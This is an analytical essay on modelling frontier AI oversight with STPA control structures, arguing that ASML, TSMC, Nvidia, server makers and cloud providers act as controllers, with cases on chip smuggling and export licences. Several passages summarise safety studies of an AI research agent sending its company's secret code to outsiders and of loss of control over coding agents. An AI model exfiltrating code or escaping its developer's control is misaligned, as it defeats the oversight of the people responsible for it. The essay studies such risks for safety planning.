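# Chipmakers and cloud providers as controllers in models of frontier AI oversight

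## Control structures and the supply chain for AI computing

Several kinds of organisation take part in the oversight of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Governments write rules, and a handful of developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the models and are subject to those rules. Other companies supply the developers with computing power, or compute. The Dutch firm ASML builds machines that print chips, Nvidia and a few others design the chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them, and large cloud companies buy them in bulk and rent them out.

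Safety engineers use a diagram called a control structure to show who can constrain whom and what information each party gets back. Published studies that apply the technique to AI have mostly included governments and developers. Chipmakers and cloud providers may also belong in the diagram, depending on what the engineers mean by control and where each supplier sits in the supply chain.

### Accidents as failures of control

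The technique comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) sets out STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of why accidents happen. Older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, and the tank bursts. The remedy is to make each part more reliable or to put a barrier between one failure and the next.

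Leveson's objection is that many accidents happen while every part does what its designers asked of it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the Mars Polar Lander as one example. The spacecraft's leg sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew such sensors did this, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. The software registered the signals as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. STAMP describes this as a failure to enforce the constraint that the engines stay on until the craft has landed, and the analyst asks why the control arrangements could not enforce it.

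A home heating system illustrates the parts of a control structure. The thermostat is the controller, its command to the boiler is the control action, and the relay that switches the boiler on is the actuator. The temperature reading is feedback. The thermostat also has a process model, which is a representation of the thing it controls. This model is very crude because it treats the whole house as being as warm as the hallway where the thermostat hangs. If a lamp is placed under the thermostat on a January night, the model becomes false. The boiler stays off and the pipes in the attic freeze, even though no component has failed.

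The system boundary separates what the analyst treats as controllable from the surroundings. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing it around whatever the designers have some control over. For a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material is inside the boundary and the wind is outside. In the house example, an open window is part of the surroundings, like the weather, if the boundary includes only the boiler and thermostat, but someone in the system is responsible for the window if the boundary also includes the household.

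Leveson gives four conditions for controlling a process:

- The controller has a goal, such as 20 degrees.
- It can act on the process.
- It has a model of the process.
- It can observe the state of the process.

A thermostat that isn't connected to the boiler can measure the temperature but can't control it. Even a controller that meets all four conditions may act too late, because measuring, sending signals and operating actuators all take time.

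People and organisations can also be controllers, and one controller can be under another. A landlord may cap the thermostat's range, and a housing code may bind the landlord. In the diagram, authority runs downward as control actions and feedback runs upward. Leveson and Thomas caution that the diagram does not assume obedience. An arrow from a regulator to a firm shows that the regulator can issue an order, but the firm may still ignore it. They also caution that influence alone is not control, which requires purposeful decisions in pursuit of a goal. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond, but has no authority over it. By this definition, a supplier that turns away a buyer to keep chips from a banned user is exercising control, while a chip shortage is only an influence, however much it holds developers back.

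STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a hazard analysis method that Leveson and her colleagues built on this theory. It has four steps. First, the analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. In the house example, the loss is a flood and the hazard is water in the pipes near freezing. Second, the analyst models the control structure. Third, the analyst asks how each control action could cause a hazard. Fourth, the analyst looks for reasons why a controller might issue such an action, or why a sound command might never take effect.

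The third step uses a fixed list of four kinds of unsafe control action. The table applies the list to the thermostat and to Leveson and Thomas's example, an airliner's automatic brakes.

| Unsafe control action | Home heating | Aircraft brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The boiler stays off while the pipes approach freezing | No braking after landing, although the crew armed the system |
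| Given when it causes a hazard | The boiler lights while its flue is blocked | Braking during a normal takeoff |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The boiler lights after the pipes have frozen | Braking starts too long after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The boiler cuts out before heat reaches the attic | Braking ends before the aircraft slows to taxi speed |

Leveson and Thomas hold that the list is complete. An action of the wrong size or in the wrong direction falls under the second kind. Every entry must include its context, because braking is right when a plane is landing but dangerous when it is taking off. Whether selling a chip is dangerous also depends on the context.

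STPA is a worst-case method that gives no probabilities, and analysts record an unsafe action even where a safeguard already exists. Applied to chip supply, it can show that a hazard is possible and which controller is in a position to stop it, but not how often the hazard will occur. Leveson, who invented STPA, reports that it found everything the older methods found, and more, in every comparison, but the handbook offers little detail to support this. The theory also covers deliberate harm. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, treats security, like safety, as a control problem. Without that extension, the method would suit chip supply poorly, because people who divert chips are trying to defeat the controls.

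### From lithography machines to rented chips

ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a second supplier is unlikely to appear quickly. Chip factories also depend on other toolmakers. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, lists the Japanese firms Tokyo Electron, SCREEN and Advantest.

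The most important user of the EUV machines is TSMC, a foundry, meaning a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Its AI customers include Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to the market researchers at IDC (2026). Estimates of its market share vary with what the analyst counts:

- TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%.
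- Counterpoint Research arrives at nearly the same figure, 73% for the first quarter.
- IDC forecasts only 44% for 2026, but of a much wider industry that includes companies making chips for themselves.

All these figures also cover phone chips and older production processes, so they understate TSMC's dominance in AI hardware. BlueDot Impact puts TSMC's share of advanced chips alone at around 90%.

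TSMC has some competition in leading-edge chipmaking. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung beat TSMC to market with products made on 2-nanometre processes, the newest generation. Those products were processors for laptops and phones, though, and customers who want AI chips in volume still have few manufacturers to choose from. TrendForce reports that demand for AI chips kept TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines fully booked. A second bottleneck is advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. IDC puts TSMC's target for its main packaging process at 125,000 wafers a month.

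Nvidia, which owns no chip factory, designs AI chips, has TSMC make them, and sells them to almost anyone the law allows. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues cited an Nvidia share above 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI work. That figure excluded custom chips such as Google's TPUs, and custom chips have since become a large part of the total. BlueDot Impact now puts Nvidia's share of sales at about 70%. The research group Epoch AI, in its *AI Chip Sales* database, attributes the large majority of the world's AI compute to five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. Real performance can differ from these rated speeds.

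Google's TPUs amounted to almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That is about a fifth of the world total. But Google obtains TPUs through partners such as Broadcom, itself a TSMC customer, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's probably still depends on TSMC to make them.

Server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn mount the chips on boards, add memory, networking and cooling, and sell the finished machines. A standard Nvidia system holds eight chips and draws about 10 kilowatts. Server making involves more companies than any other step in the chain. Resellers often stand between the server maker and the final user, which is one of the openings smugglers exploit.

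Very large data-centre operators, or hyperscalers, own most AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. These figures go out of date quickly because the capacity added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, by Epoch AI's estimate.

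All of the five except Meta rent capacity to others, and two of the leading developers depend on such rentals almost entirely. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Compute in use |
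|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |

The ranges around these figures are wide; Google DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The five add up to roughly 6 million, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million. Most AI chips are therefore used for something other than frontier development, and a supplier trying to spot a frontier training run has to distinguish it from a great deal of other work.

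Some companies also fill more than one role. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains frontier models and rents capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor. SpaceX, which owns a frontier developer, now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. A control structure has to show such a company in more than one place, sometimes as the controller of its rivals.

### Why policy researchers saw compute as governable

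The standard argument for governing AI through its hardware comes from Sastry and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They credit T. Hwang's 2018 work as a precursor. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute, and they argue that four properties make compute the easiest of these to govern.

Large AI computing clusters are detectable because they use so much power and space. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs a large building. OpenAI's whole fleet reached 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025, according to the company.

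Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A chip busy with one customer's work also cannot do another's. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and look up their speeds, which is hard to do with talent.

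And a small number of firms make it, as the previous pages describe.

Oversight through chipmakers and cloud providers has acknowledged weaknesses. Satellite images may reveal a data centre, though not one underground or inside another industrial site, and they do not show what the chips are computing. To find that out, the data centre's owner would have to monitor its customers and report on them, which would reduce their privacy. Dangerous specialised models may need little compute. Efficiency gains also weaken the approach over time. BlueDot Impact cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months.

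The properties meet about half of Leveson's four conditions for a controller. Detectability and quantifiability help with observation, excludability provides a means to act, and concentration limits the number of companies that have to act. But the hardware does not supply a goal. A cloud company may be able to see a worrying customer and cut it off, yet have good commercial reasons to do neither. Counting chips also does not give the company a correct model of what the customer is doing with them.

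Governments already set one goal from outside, through export licences. An export licence lets an exporter send a controlled product to a particular buyer and destination, often for a stated use and with conditions. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which products need a licence and for which destinations, rules on applications, and pursues violations. Its rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including those TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan. The United States introduced its first extensive controls on AI chips for China in late 2022 and has revised them repeatedly since.

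In a control structure, BIS takes a control action on the exporter when it refuses a licence. The exporter, rather than BIS, handles the goods. It works out whether the product needs a licence, identifies the buyer, and ships or withholds the order.

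## Redrawing the oversight model with suppliers inside it

When a government licenses chip exports, it controls the chips through the exporter. Most published diagrams of AI oversight leave out the exporter because they start after a developer has obtained its computing power. Adding the companies that supplied it changes who counts as a controller and which hazards the diagram can describe.

### The small model

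The small model has the government at the top and outside evaluators beside it. The government makes rules for developers. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Evaluators test the developer's models and report what they find. The developer trains its AI, limits which systems it can reach, and shuts it down when something goes wrong. Feedback travels up through activity logs, test results and incident reports.

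Chips belong to the surroundings in this model. They arrive when the developer needs them, and nobody in the diagram decides whether they should.

Most published STPA studies of frontier AI draw even less than this. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, studied an AI agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company and might send the company's secret code to outsiders. He drew the system boundary around the company and listed 13 entities inside it, including the agent's users, a safety team and several AI monitors. The only entity he listed outside it was the internet. A typical unsafe control action in his analysis is that the safety team shuts the agent down too late after an attempted theft.

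*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) is narrower still, analysing a single loop in which a human controls a process that contains AI. To produce a general list of the ways such a loop can fail, it leaves out company management, regulators and people who deliberately subvert the controls, a group that would include chip smugglers.

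In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used three methods to examine a coding agent at a generic frontier developer. Their STPA has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself. STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) is used to find gaps in an organisation's account of how it intends to operate, and they pieced that account together from public safety frameworks and laws. Their STECA model has 15 controllers, some human and some automated, all within the company. FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) is used to study how ordinary variation in everyday work can add up to an accident. Compute does appear in the FRAM model, as a service from the developer's own platform engineers, but Carlucci and colleagues treat it as a background function that stays stable throughout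 a coding task.

That assumption is sensible for a coding task, because someone who wants to know whether an engineer can stop an agent within half an hour has little reason to model TSMC. It fails when the question is who can assemble enough chips to train such an agent.

Of the four frontier AI analyses discussed here, only *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System* includes suppliers. It is an undated independent work on the website of an author who goes by ccabos. It covers the whole political economy of AI, and its 14 kinds of controller include national governments, capital markets and labour ministries. Chip designers, foundries, large clouds and energy companies share one layer, which omits toolmakers and server makers. The analysis lists 26 control actions. Checking each against the four kinds of unsafe control action means examining 104 combinations. The analysis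 reports 65 unsafe control actions and derives nine loss scenarios and 22 remedies from them.

The ccabos analysis also argues for the long list on the grounds that failures occur in the connections between actors, and an analyst can't see a connection if the model leaves out one of the actors. This is the basic case for a larger model, though merging all the suppliers into one layer hides the connections between them.

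### Suppliers as controllers

In the larger model, five kinds of supplier stand between governments and the users of compute. Governments act on the suppliers through export rules, and the suppliers act on their customers by refusing orders, attaching conditions or cutting off service. A frontier developer is one customer among many, so the diagram also needs places for resellers, foreign data-centre companies and anyone who trains a large model without a government's knowledge.

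Suppliers also control one another. ASML can decline to service a factory's machines, and Nvidia can decline to sell to a cloud provider. A refusal near the start of the supply chain affects everyone further along but may take years to do so, while a cloud provider's refusal affects one customer and can take effect within minutes.

The ccabos analysis puts suppliers below developers because developers pay clouds and clouds pay foundries. Authority over access to compute mostly runs the other way, from suppliers to developers. A developer can offer a cloud more money, but it cannot order the cloud to supply chips unless a contract already binds the cloud. The larger model therefore puts the cloud above the developer for access to compute.

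| Supplier | Responsibility | Control actions | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Keep restricted machines out of barred chip factories | Refuse a machine order; withhold parts; withdraw service | Orders, installation visits, service records | Which factory has each machine, and what chips it can print |
| TSMC | Make advanced chips only for permitted customers | Reject a design; stop production; hold finished chips | Design files, ownership checks, order volumes | Who is behind a design, and what the chip is for |
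| Nvidia | Sell restricted chips only to permitted users | Refuse an order; block a customer; withhold support | Orders, reports from partners, site visits, support requests | Who will use the chips, and where |
| Server makers | Deliver finished machines to the declared user | Refuse an order; hold a shipment; refuse repairs | Serial numbers, delivery papers, repair claims | Whether the buyer will keep the machines at the declared site |
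| Clouds | Keep barred users out and notice dangerous use | Reject a customer; cap capacity; suspend an account | Identity and payment records, chip-hours, network traffic | Who the customer is, and what kind of work is running |

The responsibilities are the ones a safety analyst would assign. Export law already imposes parts of them, while some of the cloud providers' duties exist only as proposals. The feedback column lists what a supplier could observe in its ordinary business, though a company may collect less or never look at the data it has.

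Suppliers differ in how fully they meet the four conditions for a controller: a goal, a way to act, a model of the system and a way to observe it.

ASML is well placed to observe and act. Its machines are few, enormous and dependent on regular maintenance, so the company can find out where they are and can still act after a sale. It has a good model of the machines but a poor one of what their owners do with the output. A factory that prints phone chips can also print AI chips, and service records may not show which it is printing. ASML's actions also take effect slowly, because a machine already in place can go on producing for years even if ASML refuses to sell its owner another.

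TSMC sees a chip in more detail than any other supplier because it needs the design to make one, and it can stop production at any stage. But it may not know who the real customer is, since a front company can submit a design on behalf of a barred one, and the files may look the same. Once TSMC hands over the finished chips, it depends on others to learn where they went.

Nvidia can refuse to sell a chip, but it has less power after the sale. It can still withhold software updates and technical help, though a chip that already works may keep working without them. Nvidia also gets less feedback with each intermediary. If it sells to a server maker, which sells to a reseller, which sells to a data centre, its beliefs about the final user depend largely on what those companies have told it.

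Server makers handle the complete machine and know the delivery address, so they are well placed to notice an odd shipment. But there are many of them, so a buyer turned away by one can try another. A correct delivery is also weak evidence of where the machines will be a week later, because the buyer may move them.

Cloud providers are best at intervening, because they keep the chips in their own buildings and can suspend a customer halfway through a job. They can also observe customers continuously, though mostly from the outside. Chip-hours and network traffic suggest that a customer is training a large model, but they don't show whether the result will be a weather model or a tool for breaking into networks.

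The goal is the uncertain condition for all five, because each control action in the table loses the company a sale or risks offending a customer. Under STAMP, a controller may have several goals, and a conflict between them is a common reason why a controller that could have acted did not. Here the conflict is between making sales and following the export rules.

### Nvidia as controller or actuator

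A sceptic could accept the table and still object that most of these companies control nothing, because they carry out decisions the government makes. On that view, Nvidia is only an actuator, like the relay in the heating system.

The view fits part of what Nvidia does. If BIS refuses a licence, Nvidia may not ship, whatever it thinks of the buyer. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a formal notice that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. Once Nvidia is under that legal duty, it has almost nothing left to decide.

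Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took a similar line in a five-page statement to two House committees on 1 December 2026. *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huang believes the company has obeyed every export control and national security law. In the arrangement the headline describes, the government sets the goals and Nvidia complies. But Huang also argued against tighter export controls in the same statement, so Nvidia was trying to influence the goals as well as comply with them.

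Some of Nvidia's critics also fault the government that oversees it. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has asked why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its security concerns, why it did not vet and reject licence applications for the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, and why it adopted no new rules against smuggling. All three complaints concern control actions the government did not take or information it did not provide.

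The best evidence that Nvidia is a controller comes from its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of routing chips to China. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, quotes an Nvidia spokesperson who says that the company put Megaspeed on its block list in June 2025 and stopped all sales to it. Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled goods, and it was not the subject of an "is informed" letter. By Nvidia's account, then, it used its own discretion to cut off a customer without being ordered to.

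It is less clear how freely Nvidia made the decision. A government timeline shows that Commerce Department investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records the month before. Nvidia may have taken the request as a hint to stop selling, but it was not an order, and Nvidia had to decide how to interpret it.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the accusations remain unproven. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* found no public charges or court filings as of 1 December 2026. The case shows how much discretion Nvidia has, whether or not Megaspeed is guilty.

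Huang's own defence also treats Nvidia as a controller. He told the House committees that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. That is a claim about Nvidia's process model, which a mere relay would not have. According to Meeks, Huang accepted under oath the same day that some chips had reached China, which he had earlier denied. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, while maintaining that the company had complied with the law. Both statements can be true, because a controller can follow all its rules and still be wrong about its customers.

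There are signs that this process model was weak, at least at the top of the company. In a summary of the interview, the Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority said that Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Megaspeed had bought, what checks Nvidia had made on it, or why Nvidia stopped selling to it. Others at Nvidia may have known these details, and the summary comes from politicians who are investigating Huang.

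Nvidia is therefore an actuator when BIS has already ruled on the product and the buyer, and a controller when it chooses among buyers whom the law permits. One way to tell which role applies is to ask whether two companies could obey the same rule and still treat the same customer differently. Before June 2025, a more suspicious company could have dropped Megaspeed, and a less suspicious one could have kept it as a customer after that date until the government told it to stop or it learned of diversion.

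Whether the model treats Nvidia as an actuator or a controller determines where the analyst looks for causes. An actuator can fail by never receiving a command or by carrying one out badly. A controller may also have held a false belief, ignored a warning or put revenue first. Mistaking a controller for an actuator is the worse error because it leaves out these additional causes, while the opposite mistake only wastes some of the analyst's time. The larger model therefore treats Nvidia as a controller that BIS in turn controls.

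One drawback of adding suppliers to the diagram is that it can seem to blame them. If Nvidia appears as the controller of its customers, a government that withheld information may find it easier to blame Nvidia. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) regard such modelling choices as political for similar reasons. They studied a Dutch city's software for assessing welfare claims, but the point also applies to chip exports. The diagram should show BIS's duty to inform exporters as clearly as the exporters' duty to check their buyers.

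Nvidia also has a place among the developers, having joined a White House accord on AI in September 2026 alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By the end of 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce a process for internal controls that check its models' alignment. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

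The accord is voluntary. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it "nonbinding" and its signatories "frontier labs". The label "frontier labs" suits the milestones, which cover how models behave but not who may buy a chip. Nvidia is thus asked to monitor models, as OpenAI is, and the accord adds nothing to Nvidia's row in the supplier table. The same is true of Google and SpaceX as companies that rent out computing capacity.

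### A test for hazards that need the larger model

Every AI model runs on somebody's chips, so suppliers have some connection to almost every AI hazard. This makes it easy to overstate what adding them to an oversight model reveals. The addition reveals a hazard that the smaller model misses only if no unsafe control action by the smaller model's controllers describes that hazard.

Mylius's unsafe control action about late shutdown describes an agent copying secret code to an outside server while the safety team hesitates, so the small model is enough for that case.

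Suppose next that a government orders a developer to halt a training run, and the developer moves the run to rented chips and continues. A cloud provider could help stop this, so including suppliers adds a remedy. But the hazard was visible without them, because the small model already contains the unsafe control action, the developer's failure to halt the run when ordered to.

Chip smuggling gives a different result. A reseller might order servers for a data centre in Malaysia and then send them to a barred user in China. In the small model, the government regulates developers, the evaluators test models and the developer manages its AI. Each could do its job perfectly and the smuggling could still happen, because none of them sells or ships the servers. The larger model has several entries that cover this case. For instance, Nvidia might approve a sale although the buyer intends to divert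 the chips, or a server maker might keep shipping after its repair records stop making sense.

An analyst who adds export licences to the government's actions in the small model, so that it covers smuggling, must also add the exporter who applies for the licence and ships the goods, because a licence decision has to act on someone. Adding the exporter turns the small model into the larger one.

Unmonitored training runs are less clear-cut, because whether one passes the test depends on who the developer is. An analyst could record such a run as a failure by the small model's government to order an evaluation when a dangerous model is in training. This works if the government knows the developer and neglects to act, but it works badly if no regulator has heard of the company, because the small model has no box to receive the order and no feedback that could reveal the company's existence.

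A blunter objection to redrawing the model is that people already knew about smuggling. Export-control specialists and politicians worried about it without drawing control structures. The Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave a fair summary of the problem without a diagram in his opening statement on 3 December 2026, which appears in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Scott named chip smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access to chips abroad, and asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight".

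STPA did not discover chip smuggling, as the objection says. The test is only whether each model can include a given hazard, and a formal model of oversight can leave out a hazard that people already know about. An organisation that plans its safeguards from the small model will then assign nobody to that hazard.

Adding suppliers to the diagram does not guarantee that an analysis will find the risks they involve, either. The ccabos analysis includes chip designers, foundries and cloud providers, but none of its nine loss scenarios covers smuggling or unmonitored training. The scenario closest to the suppliers concerns long contracts that reserve capacity for a few large developers and shut out smaller ones. Smuggling and unmonitored training are probably missing because the analysis started from losses concerning jobs, economic power and war between states. The method produces a smuggling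 scenario only if someone has listed a loss that smuggling could cause.

The evidence that a wider view finds new hazards comes from outside frontier AI. In the Dutch study, de Troya and colleagues held workshops, interviews and surveys with eight people from the city administration, civil society groups and the offices of municipal ombudsmen, who handle citizens' complaints. Their maps showed hazards that the researchers could not have identified from the city's public register of algorithms alone, including citizens' inability to contest a wrong decision. But the participants contributed their own knowledge as well as adding boxes to the maps, and the study can't separate the two effects.

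The larger model could have added a more exact list of questions to the smuggling debate. In STPA's fourth step, the analyst asks where each controller gets its beliefs and how they might be wrong. For Nvidia, that question quickly leads to BIS. Commerce investigators had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker, but Nvidia says it never received a formal warning. An analyst going through the diagram would have had to ask whether BIS tells exporters about customers it suspects, and what an exporter should do in the meantime. Meeks asked the first question publicly in December 2026, long after the sales. Nobody can say whether a diagram would have led someone to ask it earlier, or whether BIS would have changed its practice, since investigators sometimes have good reasons not to warn a suspect's supplier.

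### The cost of a larger model

The table lists three control actions for each of the five suppliers, or 15 in total. Checking each one against the four kinds of unsafe control action adds 60 cells. Governments also need new rows, because they now act on suppliers as well as developers. Most of the work comes after this, in tracing causes, because each unsafe action can have many.

Few measurements of that work exist. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers applied STPA part-time for five months to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for a modest effort, but the Google team was examining its own company's systems. An analyst of the chip supply would need sales records from Nvidia, delivery papers from server makers, usage data from clouds and whatever BIS knows.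 Some of these parties compete with one another, and some are under investigation.

Even for a single developer, Carlucci and colleagues write, a full operational model would have split monitoring, code review, access control and other functions into so many parts that the diagram would be too dense for their purpose. They also left harm to society out of their list of losses, because they thought mixing it with the developer's losses would blur the boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to yield practical requirements. A model that runs from ASML to an AI agent's shell commands would have both problems.

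Software can do part of the work. Carlucci and colleagues used one language model to propose loss scenarios for each unsafe control action and another to group them into types. They warn that this can skew which scenarios get attention and does not ensure full coverage. Missing records also remain a problem, because neither a language model nor an analyst can supply them.

Analysts would also disagree more. Where to draw the boundary and who counts as a controller are matters of judgement, and Carlucci and colleagues expect different people to derive different structures and hazards from the same sources. Nvidia, for example, could arguably be a controller, an actuator or a developer. The method makes such choices open to inspection but does not settle them.

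The most practical way to keep the larger model manageable is to limit its detail. An analyst who wants to understand chip supply can draw the developer as one box and leave out its code reviewers and monitors. The model then has eight kinds of controller (governments, evaluators, five kinds of supplier and the developer), about half the number that Carlucci and colleagues found within a single company. For a question about a runaway coding agent, the analyst can restore the detail inside the developer and treat the suppliers as part of its environment. Questions that involve both, such as whether a cloud provider should cut off a developer that has lost control of its own agent, need detail on both sides and take the most work to analyse.

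## How toolmakers and foundries control which chips are made

ASML and TSMC are the suppliers furthest from frontier developers in the supply chain, and their decisions take the longest to have an effect. Their mistakes are also hard to undo, because a machine or chip keeps working after the company ships it.

### Selling and servicing chipmaking machines

Besides EUV machines, ASML sells an older type that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The most capable DUV machines, called immersion models, sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Wccftech's *China’s Chip Industry Depends on One Key Piece of Equipment from ASML* describes DUV as the only practical option for Chinese factories. SMIC uses ASML's DUV machines for its 7-nanometre-class processes. It gets such fine patterns by exposing each wafer several times, which takes longer and tends to spoil more chips.

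The United States introduced broad controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised them a year later. The controls cover only some of ASML's immersion machines. ASML needs a licence to ship the more advanced models, according to van Gerven's *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (2026). For those models, a government decides and ASML is close to being an actuator. For the rest, ASML still chooses its customers, and it has little commercial reason to turn Chinese ones away. China provides about 20% of its sales this year, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

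Refusing a sale keeps a factory from getting new machines but doesn't affect the ones it already has. If a factory owns 40 immersion lithography machines and has been buying ten more each year, a ban holds it at 40, but it can still print AI chips with those for as long as they run.

Servicing gives ASML its main control over machines already in place. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, examines how an abrupt end to ASML's sales or servicing would affect CXMT and YMTC, China's two main memory makers. Both rely heavily on ASML equipment and could produce less without this support. The decline would probably be gradual, because a factory can store spare parts in advance or strip some machines to repair others. Memory is already scarce, so lower Chinese output would also raise prices for hyperscalers and consumer electronics makers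 elsewhere.

Withdrawing service also weakens the control structure, because if ASML's engineers stop visiting, the company loses both feedback about its machines and the means of acting on them.

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban exports of all immersion DUV machines to China. It would also name five Chinese chip companies as restricted in the statute itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allied countries would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. After that, the United States could extend its foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad with American technology.

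The March text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would have US agencies press allies to require licences for servicing machines at the listed factories, and to refuse those licences as a matter of policy. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June keeps the licence requirement for servicing but applies a presumption of denial only to exports. This softer wording matters a great deal to ASML, since a licence that officials sometimes grant would let it keep some machines running.

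Members of both chambers introduced the bill in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed it, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* By late November its supporters planned to attach it to the annual defence authorisation act, and negotiators were still working on the text. It had not become law by 5 December. Chris McGuire, who favours tighter controls, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that he expected Congress to pass it by the end of the year.

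The act would add an arrow from Congress to BIS in the control structure. An administration can currently tighten or loosen equipment controls by changing its own rules. Under the act, it would need Congress to change the law, so the controls would be harder to bargain away and harder to correct.

### The dies that reached Huawei

TSMC's main decision is whose designs to accept, and its best-known mistake concerns Huawei, which it stopped supplying in September 2020 because of US sanctions. Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* reports that four years later TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found that TSMC had made a die inside it. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits before packaging.

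The order had come from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. According to TechSpot, two unnamed people told Reuters that Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC. Sophgo says it obeyed the law and has no direct business links with Huawei. No court has ruled on the matter.

TSMC could see the design files, the customer's name and the size of the orders. Sophgo had ties to Bitmain, a large maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines, so an order for many processors may not have looked strange. But TSMC had an unusually good clue, because it had manufactured Huawei's original Ascend 910 and the Sophgo chip closely resembled it, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm*. It is unclear whether anyone at TSMC compared the two designs before production began.

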